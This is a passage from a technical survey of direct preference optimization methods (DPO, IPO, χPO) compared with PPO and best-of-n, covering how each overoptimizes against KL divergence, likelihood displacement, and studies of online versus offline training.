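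This explains why we can't compare losses between values of β, but it doesn't make accuracy a useful signal. Accuracy depends only on whether Δ is positive, so multiplying by β doesn't affect it. To find the peak, developers still have to generate responses at several checkpoints and have a person or another model judge them.

### How far the evidence goes

The main experiment uses one model's judgments as its gold measure and doesn't check them against a second judge or human comparisons, so the true peak could be at a lower or higher KL divergence than the measured one.

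Rafailov and colleagues also did not run best-of-n or PPO. Their experiment shows that direct methods can pass a peak, but not whether the peak comes at a lower KL than it would for PPO with the same data and judge. Their curves resemble the earlier PPO curves only in shape. Their largest model had 6.9 billion parameters, and they say they lacked the resources to test larger ones. Since overoptimization weakened with size in their own results, extrapolating its severity to much larger models would be risky.

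### Later KL–performance curves

*KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2025) plots win rate against KL for DPO and two alternatives. The paper's proposed method, ε-DPO, chooses a slightly different β for each preference pair during training. The other, TR-DPO, updates the reference policy during training, either by replacing it at intervals or by gradually mixing in the trained policy's weights.

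To choose β, ε-DPO estimates what the policy would look like if β were slightly smaller or larger. The tilting formula makes this possible. The optimal policy for β/λ is proportional to

π_β(y | x)^λ π_ref(y | x)^(1 − λ)

so a policy trained at one β can be extrapolated to another nearby. Lee and colleagues apply this to each token, using λ = 1 + ε for the smaller β and λ = 1 − ε for the larger one. They need no extra runs of the model, because DPO already computes the outputs of both policies.

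ε-DPO uses a smaller β for a pair if doing so would increase the preferred response's log-probability relative to the rejected one's and a larger β would reduce it. In the opposite case it uses the larger β, and otherwise it leaves β unchanged. After each update, the average of the chosen values becomes the new starting β. With ε = 0.01, each adjustment is about 1%, but the adjustments can accumulate over a run.

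One comparison of DPO, ε-DPO and two versions of TR-DPO used Gemma 2 2B and Anthropic's dialogue data, with starting β values of 0.5, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.01. PairRM, a model trained to compare two responses, judged the outputs. ε-DPO's best win rate was higher than DPO's. Both versions of TR-DPO moved further from the reference policy than the other methods, and neither matched ε-DPO's win rate at the same KL. The comparison is useful for measuring efficiency because all the methods shared a reference policy, data and judge, but four values of β per method are too few to locate a peak precisely.

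Lee and colleagues also followed ε-DPO through one epoch on the 8-billion-parameter instruction-tuned Llama 3, with checkpoints every fifth of the epoch. A larger ε made both KL and the AlpacaEval 2 win rate rise faster. This looks quite different from the early peaks in the Pythia runs, but the model was also more capable, and the preference pairs consisted of its own responses, ranked by PairRM. They measured KL from the reference policy to the trained one, so these results can't be plotted on the same KL axis as the others. Still, they suggest that direct alignment doesn't always peak in the first quarter of an epoch.

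At the end of training, ε-DPO had a length-corrected win rate of 46.4% on this benchmark, compared with 40.3% for DPO. Without the KL of both final policies, we can't tell how much of the gain comes from using KL more efficiently and how much from moving to a better point on a similar curve.

### What β controls

In the derivation of DPO, β is the price of KL, and a smaller β should let the policy move further. Kruzhilov argues that in practice β also affects the speed of training. The derivative of the DPO loss with respect to the margin is

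∂L_DPO/∂Δ = −βσ(−βΔ)

At the start, Δ is zero and the derivative is −β/2. With plain gradient descent, reducing β tenfold therefore also makes the first updates ten times smaller. Measurements confirmed this over a 20-fold range of β, with the initial gradient size divided by β staying constant to within about 2%.

Suppose training effectively stops on a pair once this derivative is smaller than some tolerance τ. Setting βσ(−βΔ) = τ gives the final margin:

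Δ = (1/β) log(β/τ − 1)

This holds for β above 2τ. Below that, the gradient is too small from the start and the policy hardly moves. For τ = 0.0006, close to Kruzhilov's estimate, the formula gives a margin of 424 at β = 0.002, 275 at β = 0.01 and 51 at β = 0.1. At β = 0.001, it predicts no useful movement. The margin is largest at β ≈ 4.6τ, or about 0.0028.

Experiments with the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model roughly followed this shape. Averaged over five random seeds, the final KL was 0.83 nats per token at β = 0.002 and 0.54 at β = 0.01, but close to zero at the smallest values of β. If β simply set the strength of the KL constraint, we would expect the smallest values to produce the largest KL.

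Most developers use optimizers such as Adam instead of plain gradient descent. Adam divides each update by the recent size of the gradient, which cancels the extra factor of β unless β is tiny. Kruzhilov finds that the cancellation works well for β between 0.01 and 0.2, the usual range for DPO. Rafailov and colleagues used RMSProp, which divides updates in a similar way, so the extra factor probably doesn't explain their curves. They did find that final KL clearly depended on β.

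In the form of IPO with a target of 1/(2β), the initial gradient is proportional to 1/β, so lowering β makes the first updates larger. Using the same β for different losses therefore doesn't give equal KL or equal training speed.

Even in theory, DPO's β depends on both the KL penalty and the noise in people's choices. The derivation above assumed a fixed amount of noise. If the noise has scale s, so that the probability of preferring y_w is σ((r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))/s), and the KL penalty has coefficient λ, then β equals λ/s. Doubling both λ and s leaves the loss unchanged, so preference data alone is not enough to estimate them separately.

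As a remedy, Kruzhilov divides the DPO loss by β and subtracts a constant. This does not change the optimum, but it removes β's direct effect on update size and makes losses easier to compare between runs. Kruzhilov doesn't claim that it produces better models than carefully tuned DPO. The experiments used small models and LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, so the numbers may not carry over to full fine-tuning.

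Because β and the learning rate together determine how far a policy moves, a comparison of losses should tune both. Gorbatovski and colleagues tried at least six values of β and four learning rates for each of many direct methods. After this tuning, none clearly outperformed DPO, and many reported advantages of newer methods disappeared. They compared the best quality each method can reach, so their results don't contradict IPO's slower decline in the Pythia experiments. But the results suggest that some of IPO's apparent advantage could depend on the single learning rate used in those experiments.

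### KL drift over several epochs

A DPO run doesn't necessarily stop at the KL that the derivation implies. Its loss doesn't measure the current policy's KL, and more passes over the data can keep increasing the margins. *Proximal Preference Optimization* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proposes limiting each update with a clipped probability ratio, as PPO does, and adding an explicit KL penalty.

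The comparison after two epochs used GPT-2, a 2019 model with about 125 million parameters, and only 400 training pairs from Anthropic's dialogue data. The final KL was 1.125 nats per token for DPO, 0.865 for IPO and 2.764 for KTO, a direct method that scores preferred and rejected responses separately rather than in pairs. With clipping, the final KL was 0.871 for DPO, about the same as for IPO, and 0.409 for KTO.

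These KL divergences are large, more than 110 nats for DPO on a 100-token response. The lower value for IPO agrees with the Pythia results, but IPO had hardly learned the preferences here. Its accuracy on the 100 test pairs was 48.7%, slightly worse than guessing, so its lower KL had no visible benefit.

This is weak evidence about overoptimization. Liu and colleagues report KL only at the end of training, so their figures don't show how much of it came from the second epoch. They also measured how well each policy ranked existing responses, not how good its own responses were. A policy's KL divergence can grow large without its responses getting worse, and only judgments of those responses would show whether these policies had passed their peak quality.

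## How a method without a reward model can overoptimize

PPO overoptimizes because the policy keeps producing new responses and the proxy reward model scores some of them too highly. Offline DPO doesn't generate new responses or use a separate reward model, so it seems to have no proxy to exploit.

In DPO, the policy itself is the proxy. Its implicit reward, β times the log-ratio, assigns a value to every possible response, including those that nobody compared. When a separate reward model overrates a response, the error does harm only if the optimizer finds that response, whereas in DPO the same error means the policy already gives the response too much probability. At β = 0.1, overrating a response by 0.5 makes it e⁵ ≈ 148 times too probable relative to correctly rated responses.

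### What the loss leaves open

Take a prompt with three possible responses, A, B and C, and a uniform reference policy. Two people compare A with B and disagree, and nobody compares C. With Δ as the margin between A and B, DPO's total loss on the two labels is

−log σ(βΔ) − log σ(−βΔ)

This loss is lowest at Δ = 0, where A and B are equally probable, and C doesn't appear in it. Every policy of the form (p, p, 1 − 2p) with p above zero therefore has the same minimal loss of 1.39. Two examples are (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.001, 0.001, 0.998), and the second almost always returns C, the response that nobody compared. Rafailov and colleagues, who use this example in their 2024 study, also count (0, 0, 1) as a solution. The margin is undefined there, but policies can come arbitrarily close to it without increasing the loss.

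The KL penalty in DPO's derivation doesn't rule these policies out, because each is the exact optimum of the KL-penalized objective for some reward. At β = 0.1, returning C 99.8% of the time is optimal if C's reward is 0.69 higher than A's and B's, which is consistent with both labels.

The reference policy is also a solution, so training on both labels together would leave it unchanged. The example therefore shows only that a policy that rarely, if ever, returns C can have the same loss as one that returns little else, not that DPO would favor C. Which solution training reaches depends on the starting point, the optimizer and how a network's shared weights generalize.

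Rafailov and colleagues extend the argument to real datasets by treating the log-ratio of every possible response as an unknown. Each comparison constrains only the difference between two unknowns. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10⁹⁴ possible responses of 20 tokens, and their main experiment had about 92,000 comparisons. The matrix of comparisons is therefore rank-deficient, so many different sets of log-ratios give exactly the same margins.

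They state two conditions under which infinitely many minima of the loss put weight on unseen responses. First, every prompt must have a response that is missing from the data, which is practically always true. Second, it must be possible to change the log-probabilities of the compared responses without changing any margin. The second condition holds for any set of pairs, because lowering the log-probabilities of all the compared responses to a prompt by the same amount leaves every margin unchanged. They consider it harder to meet than the first, however, and give conflicting labels as a way to meet it. Conflicting labels matter instead because, without any, DPO's loss keeps falling as the margins grow and so has no minimum.

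For a prompt with one labeled pair, the DPO loss constrains only the ratio of the two responses' probabilities, so their sum could be 90% or one in a billion.

### The tree experiment

Rafailov and colleagues trained a small recurrent network on a toy problem to see where the probability goes. The network makes three choices in a row, each among three actions, so the possible responses form a tree with 27 endpoints. They first fine-tuned the network on three example sequences, then trained it on a single preference between two of them. For the preference training, they used the DPO, IPO and SLiC losses, each with β at 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5.

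With all three losses, a substantial share of the probability moved to sequences outside the preference pair, often concentrating on a few of them. The sequences in the pair, including the preferred one, could become much less likely. Results varied a lot between runs. In one DPO run at β = 0.1, the preferred sequence kept much of its probability, but three repetitions were noisy and distributed the probability differently. We would expect this if the loss has many solutions, though a small network trained on one pair might be unstable for other reasons too. The toy problem shows probability moving away from the data, but it has no gold reward to measure whether quality falls.

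Rafailov and colleagues also suggest a token-level mechanism. We can interpret a model's score for each possible next token as an estimate of the reward still to come. The value of an unfinished response then depends on the scores of all possible next tokens, including those that never follow it in the data. With a small β, this value is close to the highest score, so one overrated token can inflate the value of everything before it. Offline reinforcement learning has a similar problem when it relies on value estimates for untried actions. The mechanism could explain why an implicit reward that ranks the training pairs well can still produce a poor policy, but Rafailov and colleagues did not test it separately.

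### IPO's finite target

Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) identify a different weakness in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. Suppose people always prefer A to B. The Bradley-Terry model can represent this certainty only with an infinite reward difference, and the optimal policy then gives B zero probability, whatever the value of β. With a larger β, DPO's loss approaches zero at a smaller margin, but it still has no minimum.

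Finite datasets make this situation common. If 80% of people prefer A, three labelers will still all choose A about half the time, and a pair with only one label always looks unanimous.

PPO is less exposed to this problem because developers regularize its reward model, which in practice underfits such labels. The reward differences therefore stay finite, and the KL penalty still has some effect. Azar and colleagues argue that DPO loses this protection because it has no separate reward model.

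IPO instead maximizes the probability of beating a response from a fixed comparison policy, minus β times the KL divergence from the reference policy. The optimal policy is again an exponential tilt of the reference policy, with a response's win probability, w, replacing its reward. Because w lies between 0 and 1, the ratio of two responses' probabilities can change by a factor of at most exp(1/β). If the comparison policy returns A and B equally often and A always beats B, then A wins 75% of the time and B wins 25%, counting a tie as half a win. The optimal margin is the difference between these win rates, 0.5, divided by β. This equals 1/(2β), the target in one version of the IPO loss.

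If a share q of the labels on a pair favor A, the best margin is log(q/(1 − q))/β for DPO and (2q − 1)/(2β) for IPO. At β = 0.1 this gives:

| Share of labels favoring A | Best margin for DPO (nats) | Best margin for IPO (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 13.9 | 3.0 |
| 99% | 46.0 | 4.9 |
| 99.9% | 69.1 | 4.99 |
| 100% | no limit | 5.0 |

Under DPO, raising agreement from 99% to 99.9% increases the margin more than raising it from 50% to 80% does. The margin under IPO is nearly the same in the last three rows.

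A drawback of IPO's fixed target, as *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out, is that the target is relative to the reference policy. If the reference policy's log-probability for the rejected response is 8 nats higher than for the preferred one, a policy that reaches a target margin of 5 nats has zero IPO loss but still makes the rejected response about 20 times as probable as the preferred one.

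The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) reports that DPO overfitted in a synthetic test with a few possible actions, while IPO did not. But in the Pythia experiments, win rates also rose and then fell under IPO, especially with the smaller models, so *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) goes too far in saying that IPO's bounded preferences resolve DPO's overoptimization.

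A finite margin still doesn't determine the probability of C. With a target of 5, A must be 148 times as probable as B. The policy (0.993, 0.007, 0) satisfies this, and so does one that returns C 99% of the time and splits the remaining 1% between A and B in the same ratio. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) makes the general point that IPO, like DPO, controls the ratio between the two compared responses but doesn't keep the policy close to the reference policy.

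Azar and colleagues prove that IPO's loss has a unique minimum if the pairs come from a distribution that covers every response the reference policy can produce. Under that assumption, the only change that preserves every margin is adding the same amount to every response's score, which doesn't affect the policy. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) makes a similar assumption to derive an explicit formula for IPO's optimal policy. No finite set of preference pairs meets this condition for text. IPO may still drift less than DPO in practice, because its gradient vanishes once the margins reach their targets, while DPO's never quite does.

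### When preferred responses become less probable

During DPO training, the probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses often both fall. The loss still decreases as long as the rejected one falls faster. But if each response had its own independently adjustable score, DPO would raise the preferred response's score and lower the rejected one's, and the preferred response would always become more probable. The drop in the preferred response's probability must therefore come from updates to shared weights, which affect several responses at once.

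In the Pythia experiments, win rate at first rose while held-out preferred responses became less probable, so some decline in their probability is compatible with improvement. Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) examined this in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, using DPO, IPO and a hinge loss similar to SLiC's, with six settings for each. They then used a reward model to compare the outputs with those of other chat models on 433 prompts.

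Neither a higher likelihood for preferred responses nor a larger gap in likelihood between preferred and rejected ones reliably improved the results. For DPO and IPO, very large gaps often went with worse results after about 1,000 steps. A quadratic curve fit the relationship between win probability and the likelihood of preferred responses with about 25% less error than a straight line. A reduction this large suggests real curvature, although a quadratic always fits the same data at least as well as a line. Shi and colleagues report that models with a higher likelihood for preferred responses recalled facts better, while a slightly lower likelihood made outputs more diverse and helped with unfamiliar prompts.

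They propose two signs that the probability of preferred responses has fallen too far, both based on the model's ten most probable next tokens. The first is a fall in the entropy of the distribution over these tokens after an initial rise. Entropy rises at first because the tokens of preferred responses lose probability, which makes the distribution more even. It then falls if other tokens have become more probable than those tokens and the gap is growing. The second sign is a fall in the top tokens' combined probability, which makes sampling more random. A developer can check both signs without a judge, which measuring win rate requires.

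Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call the fall in the preferred response's probability *likelihood displacement*. They consider it benign if the probability moves to equally good responses and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones. In their simplest test, a model uses a single token to state whether it agrees with a sentence. They fine-tuned models on the preferred tokens, then trained each model with DPO on one prompt and one pair of responses.

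When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", its probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03, but variants such as a lowercase "yes" gained most, so the meaning stayed the same. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", its probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and several forms of "Yes" were among the tokens that gained most. These figures are averages over ten prompts. IPO gave similar results, so a finite target doesn't prevent the preferred response from losing probability.

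The cause lies in how the model scores tokens. Each token has a vector, and its score is the inner product of that vector with the model's internal state. Training on a pair moves the state in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's. Suppose, for simplicity, that the vectors have a single dimension that measures agreement, with "Yes" at 1, "No" at −1 and "Never" at −2. The difference between "No" and "Never" is +1, so training moves the state toward agreement. If the initial probabilities are 0.90 for "No" and 0.05 for each of the others, then moving the state by 2 has this effect:

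| Token | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| No (preferred) | 0.90 | 0.25 |
| Never (rejected) | 0.05 | 0.002 |
| Yes (not in the pair) | 0.05 | 0.75 |

The margin between "No" and "Never" has grown by 2 nats, as DPO requires, and the model now usually gives the opposite answer.

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity score from the internal vectors that the model computes at each token. They sum these vectors over each response in a pair, take the inner product of the two sums, and subtract the squared length of the preferred response's sum. They tested the score by training models on subsets of 512 pairs at five levels of similarity. Preferred responses gained probability when the scores were low and lost more probability as the scores rose. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict how much probability the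 preferred responses lost.

This can undermine safety training. Razin and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct generate two responses to each unsafe prompt in a set, then trained it with DPO to prefer refusals. For over 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, and a separate model chose between them. After training, the refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. When Gemma-2B-IT was trained the same way, its rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Training on only the 5% of pairs whose responses were least similar, after adjusting for length, prevented the drop.

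Adding a loss term of −log π(y_w | x), which directly rewards a high probability for the preferred response, also prevented it but raised refusal rates less than filtering did. In the three-response example, this term would select (0.5, 0.5, 0) from the tied solutions. Shi and colleagues note that the developers of Llama 3.1 and Nvidia's Nemotron used such a term, though their own results suggest that making preferred responses too probable can also reduce quality.

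These experiments explain how a policy can get worse while its training loss keeps improving, but none of them plots quality against KL, so they don't show where quality peaks.

### Chi-squared preference optimization

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, blame the KL penalty for being too weak and propose a small change to DPO, called χPO. With z as a response's probability ratio π/π_ref, it replaces DPO's implicit reward, β log z, with

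β(z + log z)

and otherwise keeps the same loss, apart from clipping very large differences. This corresponds to adding a chi-squared penalty to the KL penalty in the original objective.

The extra z greatly limits how much the probability of an overrated response can rise. If rewards span a range of R, the optimal policy under a KL penalty can raise a response's probability by a factor of up to exp(R/β). With the added penalty, the limit is 1 + R/β. For R = 1 and β = 0.1, the limits are about 22,000 and 11.

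Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with four responses, two common and two rare. Suppose there are 100 pairs of responses from the reference policy, and neither rare response appears in them, which happens about 13% of the time. Two reward models then fit the data equally well, and training may pick the wrong one. At β = 0.1 the resulting policies are:

| Response | True reward | Estimated reward | Reference | DPO | χPO |
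|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common, decent | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 40% | 93% |
| Common, poor | 0 | 0 | 49% | 0.3% | 3.7% |
| Rare, good | 1 | 0 | 0.5% | under 0.01% | 0.04% |
| Rare, poor | 0 | 1 | 0.5% | 60% | 2.9% |

The average true reward is 0.26 for the reference policy, 0.20 for DPO and 0.47 for χPO. DPO makes both common responses less probable, including the better one, so the example also reproduces the fall in the probability of preferred responses. Raising DPO's β to about 0.22 increases its average reward to 0.42, so careful tuning closes much of the gap in this example. Huang and colleagues prove that the gap becomes much more serious with more data, even when each method uses its best β. They also show that DPO with an added likelihood term can fail in the same way.

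Their main theorem compares χPO with any other policy. With probability at least 1 − δ and a suitable β, χPO's average true reward falls short of that policy's by at most a constant times

V e^(2R) √(C log(|Π|/δ)/n)

where n is the number of comparisons, V bounds the differences in implicit reward, and |Π| is the number of policies that training can choose from. C is the coverage coefficient from the analysis of best-of-n, here for the policy used as the comparison. χPO can therefore compete with any policy whose responses the data cover well. The corresponding guarantees for DPO depend on the worst-covered policy in the whole class, whether or not that policy is any good.

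The theorem assumes that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, that the compared responses come from the reference policy, and that training finds the exact optimum of the loss. It also assumes that the policy class contains the ideal policy for the combined penalty and that implicit rewards stay within a known range. The best β depends on C, which developers don't know in advance. The factor e^(2R) is about 22,000 for R = 5, so the bound is useful mainly for showing how the shortfall depends on coverage and data. Huang and colleagues prove that no method can have this kind of guarantee if preferences need not come from any reward, as when people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

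χPO doesn't remove the ties in the loss either. In the three-response example, every policy of the form (p, p, 1 − 2p) still minimizes it. The protection comes from the bound on implicit rewards, which limits how much probability a rare response can gain. For long texts, though, nearly everything the reference policy writes is missing from the data, so χPO still relies on its implicit reward generalizing to ordinary unseen responses.

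Huang and colleagues tested χPO on Reddit summaries with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. GPT-4o judged the summaries against a baseline, and the table gives average win rates over three random seeds:

| β | Epochs | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

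χPO's advantage is large when training is long or β is small. At the best setting for each method the difference is only 0.7 percentage points, well within the standard errors of 1.3 and 2.1. χPO also lost 8.5 points between one and four epochs at β = 0.05, so it can overoptimize too. In these tests, its main benefit was that a poor choice of β or training length did less damage.

The comparison between χPO and DPO also isn't at equal KL. χPO's policy had a much lower KL than DPO's at the same β, and Huang and colleagues plot win rate and KL separately over training. Part of χPO's advantage could come from staying closer to the reference policy, which DPO could also do with a larger β or less training. *SquareχPO* (2025) makes the method differentially private and robust, which is separate from the question of whether χPO reaches a higher win rate than DPO at the same KL.

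## Studies that run several methods against the same judge

No study seems to have compared best-of-n, PPO and an offline direct method on one KL axis, scored them with an independent judge, and followed all three past their peaks. An offline method learns from a fixed set of responses, while an online one keeps sampling new responses from the policy it is training (on-policy sampling). *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2023) compared best-of-n and PPO with online versions of DPO and IPO, but only up to 10 nats. *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (Amini, Vieira and colleagues, 2024) included offline DPO, but its KL comparison scored every method with the reward that method had optimized. The best evidence about peaks comes from a narrower experiment that compares online and offline training with the same loss.

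### Best-of-n, PPO and direct methods at low KL

Mudgal and colleagues used PaLM 2-XXS, a small Google model, as the reference policy. They trained a proxy reward model of the same size on Anthropic's dialogue preferences, and used a much larger model, PaLM 2-L, to measure how often each policy's answers beat the reference policy's. They varied the strength of the KL regularization for PPO, DPO and IPO. They varied n for best-of-n and calculated its KL with the usual formula.

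Best-of-n had the highest win rate at equal KL. Blockwise controlled decoding, the paper's own method, came second. It draws several continuations of a few dozen tokens, keeps the one that a learned scorer rates highest, and repeats until the response is complete. PPO and online IPO were far behind. The order was the same on Reddit summaries, where only best-of-n, controlled decoding and IPO were compared.

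In another experiment, the reward was simply the length of the response. This made the proxy and gold rewards identical, so overoptimization was impossible, yet best-of-n still beat PPO. At least part of its advantage therefore comes from gaining more proxy reward per nat of KL divergence, rather than from handling the proxy's errors better. Aminian and colleagues describe best-of-n's lead in such comparisons as a result about the true reward. That fits the length experiment, but in the dialogue experiment the judge was a different model from the proxy.

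Mudgal and colleagues trained DPO and IPO differently from the direct methods in the earlier sections. To make the comparison fairer, they sampled two responses from the current policy and used the reward model to pick the winner. Both methods therefore depend on the same proxy as PPO, and the DPO and IPO results don't apply to training on a fixed preference dataset.

The study kept KL below 10 nats because earlier work had found clear signs of overfitting beyond that. It reports no decline, but it excluded the region where one was expected. With a practical number of samples, best-of-n reaches only part of this range, since n = 50 corresponds to 2.9 nats.

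Amini and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 to write positive movie reviews, with a sentiment classifier's probability of "positive" as the reward. DPO learned from 12 pairs per prompt, built from six generated reviews. They ran PPO with 16 values of β and DPO with 11, using two or three random seeds for each. Best-of-n again did best. For the trained policies, they counted how often each method appeared on the *Pareto front*, the set of policies that no other policy beats on both score and KL:

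| Method | Share of the front for win rate | Share of the front for average reward |
|---|---|---|
| vBoN | 50% | 50% |
| DPO | 42% | 10% |
| PPO | 4% | 33% |
| BoNBoN | 4% | 7% |

BoNBoN and vBoN both train a policy to imitate best-of-n. DPO did much better than PPO on win rate but worse on average reward. Amini and colleagues suggest that this is because DPO trains on comparisons. Raising a review's score from 0.97 to 0.99 can win a comparison but adds only 0.02 to its reward. The ranking of two methods at equal KL can therefore depend on whether they are compared by win rate or average reward, even when both come from the same classifier.

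The vBoN result also bears on why PPO uses so much KL. With u as a response's rank by proxy reward, vBoN approximately maximizes

(n − 1) E[log u] − KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The tilting formula gives an optimal policy that multiplies each reference probability by a factor proportional to uⁿ⁻¹, which yields the best-of-n distribution. Amini and colleagues optimized this objective with PPO, so the vBoN and PPO rows use the same algorithm with different rewards. Some of PPO's inefficiency must therefore come from the scale and shape of its reward.

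The same classifier trained and graded the policies, so the experiment can't show overoptimization. A second experiment, on Reddit summaries, used a 2.8-billion-parameter reward model for training and a 6.9-billion-parameter one for grading. Best-of-n did best there too, and DPO was competitive only at sampling temperatures of 0.25 and 0.5. But the plots show results against temperature, not KL, and the methods were probably at different distances from the reference policy. Amini and colleagues treat PPO's β of 0.05 as equivalent to n = 100, but their conversion, n = 1/β + 1, gives n = 21.

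Both studies took the KL of best-of-n from the formula, so best-of-n's true trade-off can be better than plotted, as Beirami and colleagues point out. In May 2026, Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared best-of-n, PPO and GRPO with the highest reward possible at each KL. Best-of-n was on or near this limit at every KL they tested, while PPO and GRPO gained only a fraction of the available reward. They tested no direct method, and their result concerns the optimized reward, so it doesn't show where gold reward peaks.

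### Online and offline training with the same loss

*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) uses the IPO loss throughout and changes only the source of the responses. The offline version trains on pairs from a dataset. The online version draws two responses from the current policy at each step, and a proxy preference model picks the winner.

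The design follows Gao and colleagues' synthetic setup and covers four tasks: Reddit summaries, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues, and side-by-side comparisons from Chatbot Arena. An 11-billion-parameter gold preference model was trained on the human labels and then used to relabel the datasets. The offline policies were trained directly on the relabeled pairs, while the online policies were trained against a proxy fitted to the same pairs. Policies and proxies were T5 models with 770 million parameters. Every policy started from the same reference policy, which had been fine-tuned on both responses in each pair.

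The gold model compared each policy's responses with those of a fixed opponent on 2,048 prompts, which keeps the standard error of the win rate to about 1 percentage point. The opponent was trained online against the gold model, so a policy with a 50% win rate would match one that had direct access to gold judgments. The prompts came from the training data, and the study doesn't test how well the policies handle new ones.

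Tang and colleagues measured KL by sampling responses to 256 prompts and computing the exact next-token KL at each position, the low-noise method described earlier. They evaluated checkpoints throughout each run. For the offline version they also varied the learning rate (three values), β (0.1, 0.5 and 1) and the number of steps (4,000 or 20,000), which spread the policies over a wider range of KL. The online version had one configuration, with β = 0.1 and 4,000 steps of 32 pairs each, or 128,000 newly labeled pairs. The main text gives IPO's target margin as β/2, which would allow the policy to move further from the reference policy as β increases, contrary to the paper's own description. The general formula in the appendix gives the usual 1/(2β), or 5 nats at β = 0.1.

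Win rate rose and then fell with KL for both versions. Online training generally had the higher win rate at equal KL, and its peak was higher on all four tasks. The difference was large for summaries and helpfulness and smaller for the other two. Tang and colleagues plot the peaks but don't list their win rates or KL values, so the size of the gap is hard to state precisely.

This result wasn't obvious in advance. In ordinary reinforcement learning, online methods have an advantage because they observe true rewards. Here the online policy's proxy was trained on the same pairs as the offline dataset, so the policy received no additional human or gold judgments.

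### What on-policy sampling changes

In the earlier three-response example, where the dataset compares only A and B, offline training never evaluates C, however probable it becomes. In online training, once the policy gives C half its probability, half of the sampled pairs compare C with A or B, and training can lower C's probability if the proxy rates it below them. If the proxy overrates C, online training makes the problem worse. On-policy sampling therefore removes policy errors that the preference data leave unconstrained, but it exposes the policy to the proxy's errors, which is why online training still overoptimizes.

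It also changes what the IPO loss penalizes. With Δ as the margin, the loss (Δ − 1/(2β))² expands into the squared margin, a term proportional to the margin, and a constant. If both responses come from the current policy, the average gradient of the squared margin is four times the gradient of KL(π ‖ π_ref). The average update then moves the policy toward higher values of

P(π beats the current policy, according to the proxy) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

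where the current policy serves as a fixed opponent for that update. This closely resembles PPO's objective, with a win probability in place of the reward. In offline IPO, the squared margin is an average over the dataset's responses instead, so it doesn't directly penalize a shift of probability to responses outside the dataset.

### Data coverage, data quality and other explanations

Tang and colleagues tested whether online training beats offline training only because it uses more varied responses. They saved all the pairs from an online run and trained an offline policy on them. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduced the online run almost exactly. After random shuffling, the offline policy did little better than one trained on the original dataset, except on Chatbot Arena. Light shuffling did no harm. So it seems to matter that the policy trains on responses close to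 those it would currently generate, even if a slightly different version generated them.

Training on better responses didn't solve the problem either. Tang and colleagues generated both sides of every pair with the final online policy, which had a high win rate, and had the gold model label them. Offline training on these pairs improved the reference policy only slightly. They think this conflicts with IPO's theory, in which the ideal solution improves on the policy that generated the dataset, and suspect that the dataset covers too few of the possible responses. But the theory guarantees less than that, because IPO's objective also subtracts β for each nat of movement from the reference policy. Its optimum therefore needn't perform as well as a dataset policy that is many nats from the reference.

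Results on further datasets suggest that distance from the reference policy is the important factor. Pairing a response from the reference policy with one from an online policy after 800 steps worked much better than pairing responses from online policies after 800 and 4,000 steps. Both datasets contrast weaker responses with stronger ones, but only the first includes responses that the offline policy is likely to generate when training begins.

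The offline policies, whose loss trains them to rank responses, ranked 60–70% of the dataset's pairs correctly. The online policies were slightly below 50% but still wrote better responses. The proxy was more accurate than any policy, but its accuracy fell as the online policy moved away from the data, which helps explain the decline in online win rates. Ranking accuracy didn't predict win rate among the offline policies, as in the Pythia experiments of Rafailov and colleagues.

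They also replaced IPO with a loss that only raises the probability of the winning response. The gap remained on most tasks, but shuffled online data now worked about as well as online training. How much the sampling order matters therefore depends on the loss, and coverage may explain the gap for this simpler loss but not for IPO.

Tang and colleagues also tried policies of 3 and 11 billion parameters with the same proxy, and the gap narrowed only slowly with size. Peak win rates rose with size, but the 3-billion-parameter policies peaked at about the same KL as the 770-million-parameter ones. This resembles Gao and colleagues' result for PPO more than the Pythia results, in which small directly trained policies overoptimized much sooner. The agreement is approximate because each size had its own reference policy and KL estimates for the 3-billion-parameter policies used only 32 prompts.

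### The comparisons side by side

The table also includes the 2023 paper that introduced DPO, in which Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with PPO on a sentiment task. "Not given" means the value does not appear in the study's text.

| Study | Methods | Gold measure | KL range | Best at low KL | Peak of each method | Decline observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues, four tasks | Online and offline IPO | Win rate, 11B gold model | Not given | Online IPO | Online higher on every task; values not given | Yes, for both |
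| Mudgal and colleagues, dialogue | Best-of-n, PPO, online DPO, online IPO | Win rate, PaLM 2-L | Below 10 nats | Best-of-n | Not given | None reported |
| Mudgal and colleagues, summaries | Best-of-n, online IPO | Win rate, PaLM 2-L | Below 10 nats | Best-of-n | Not given | None reported |
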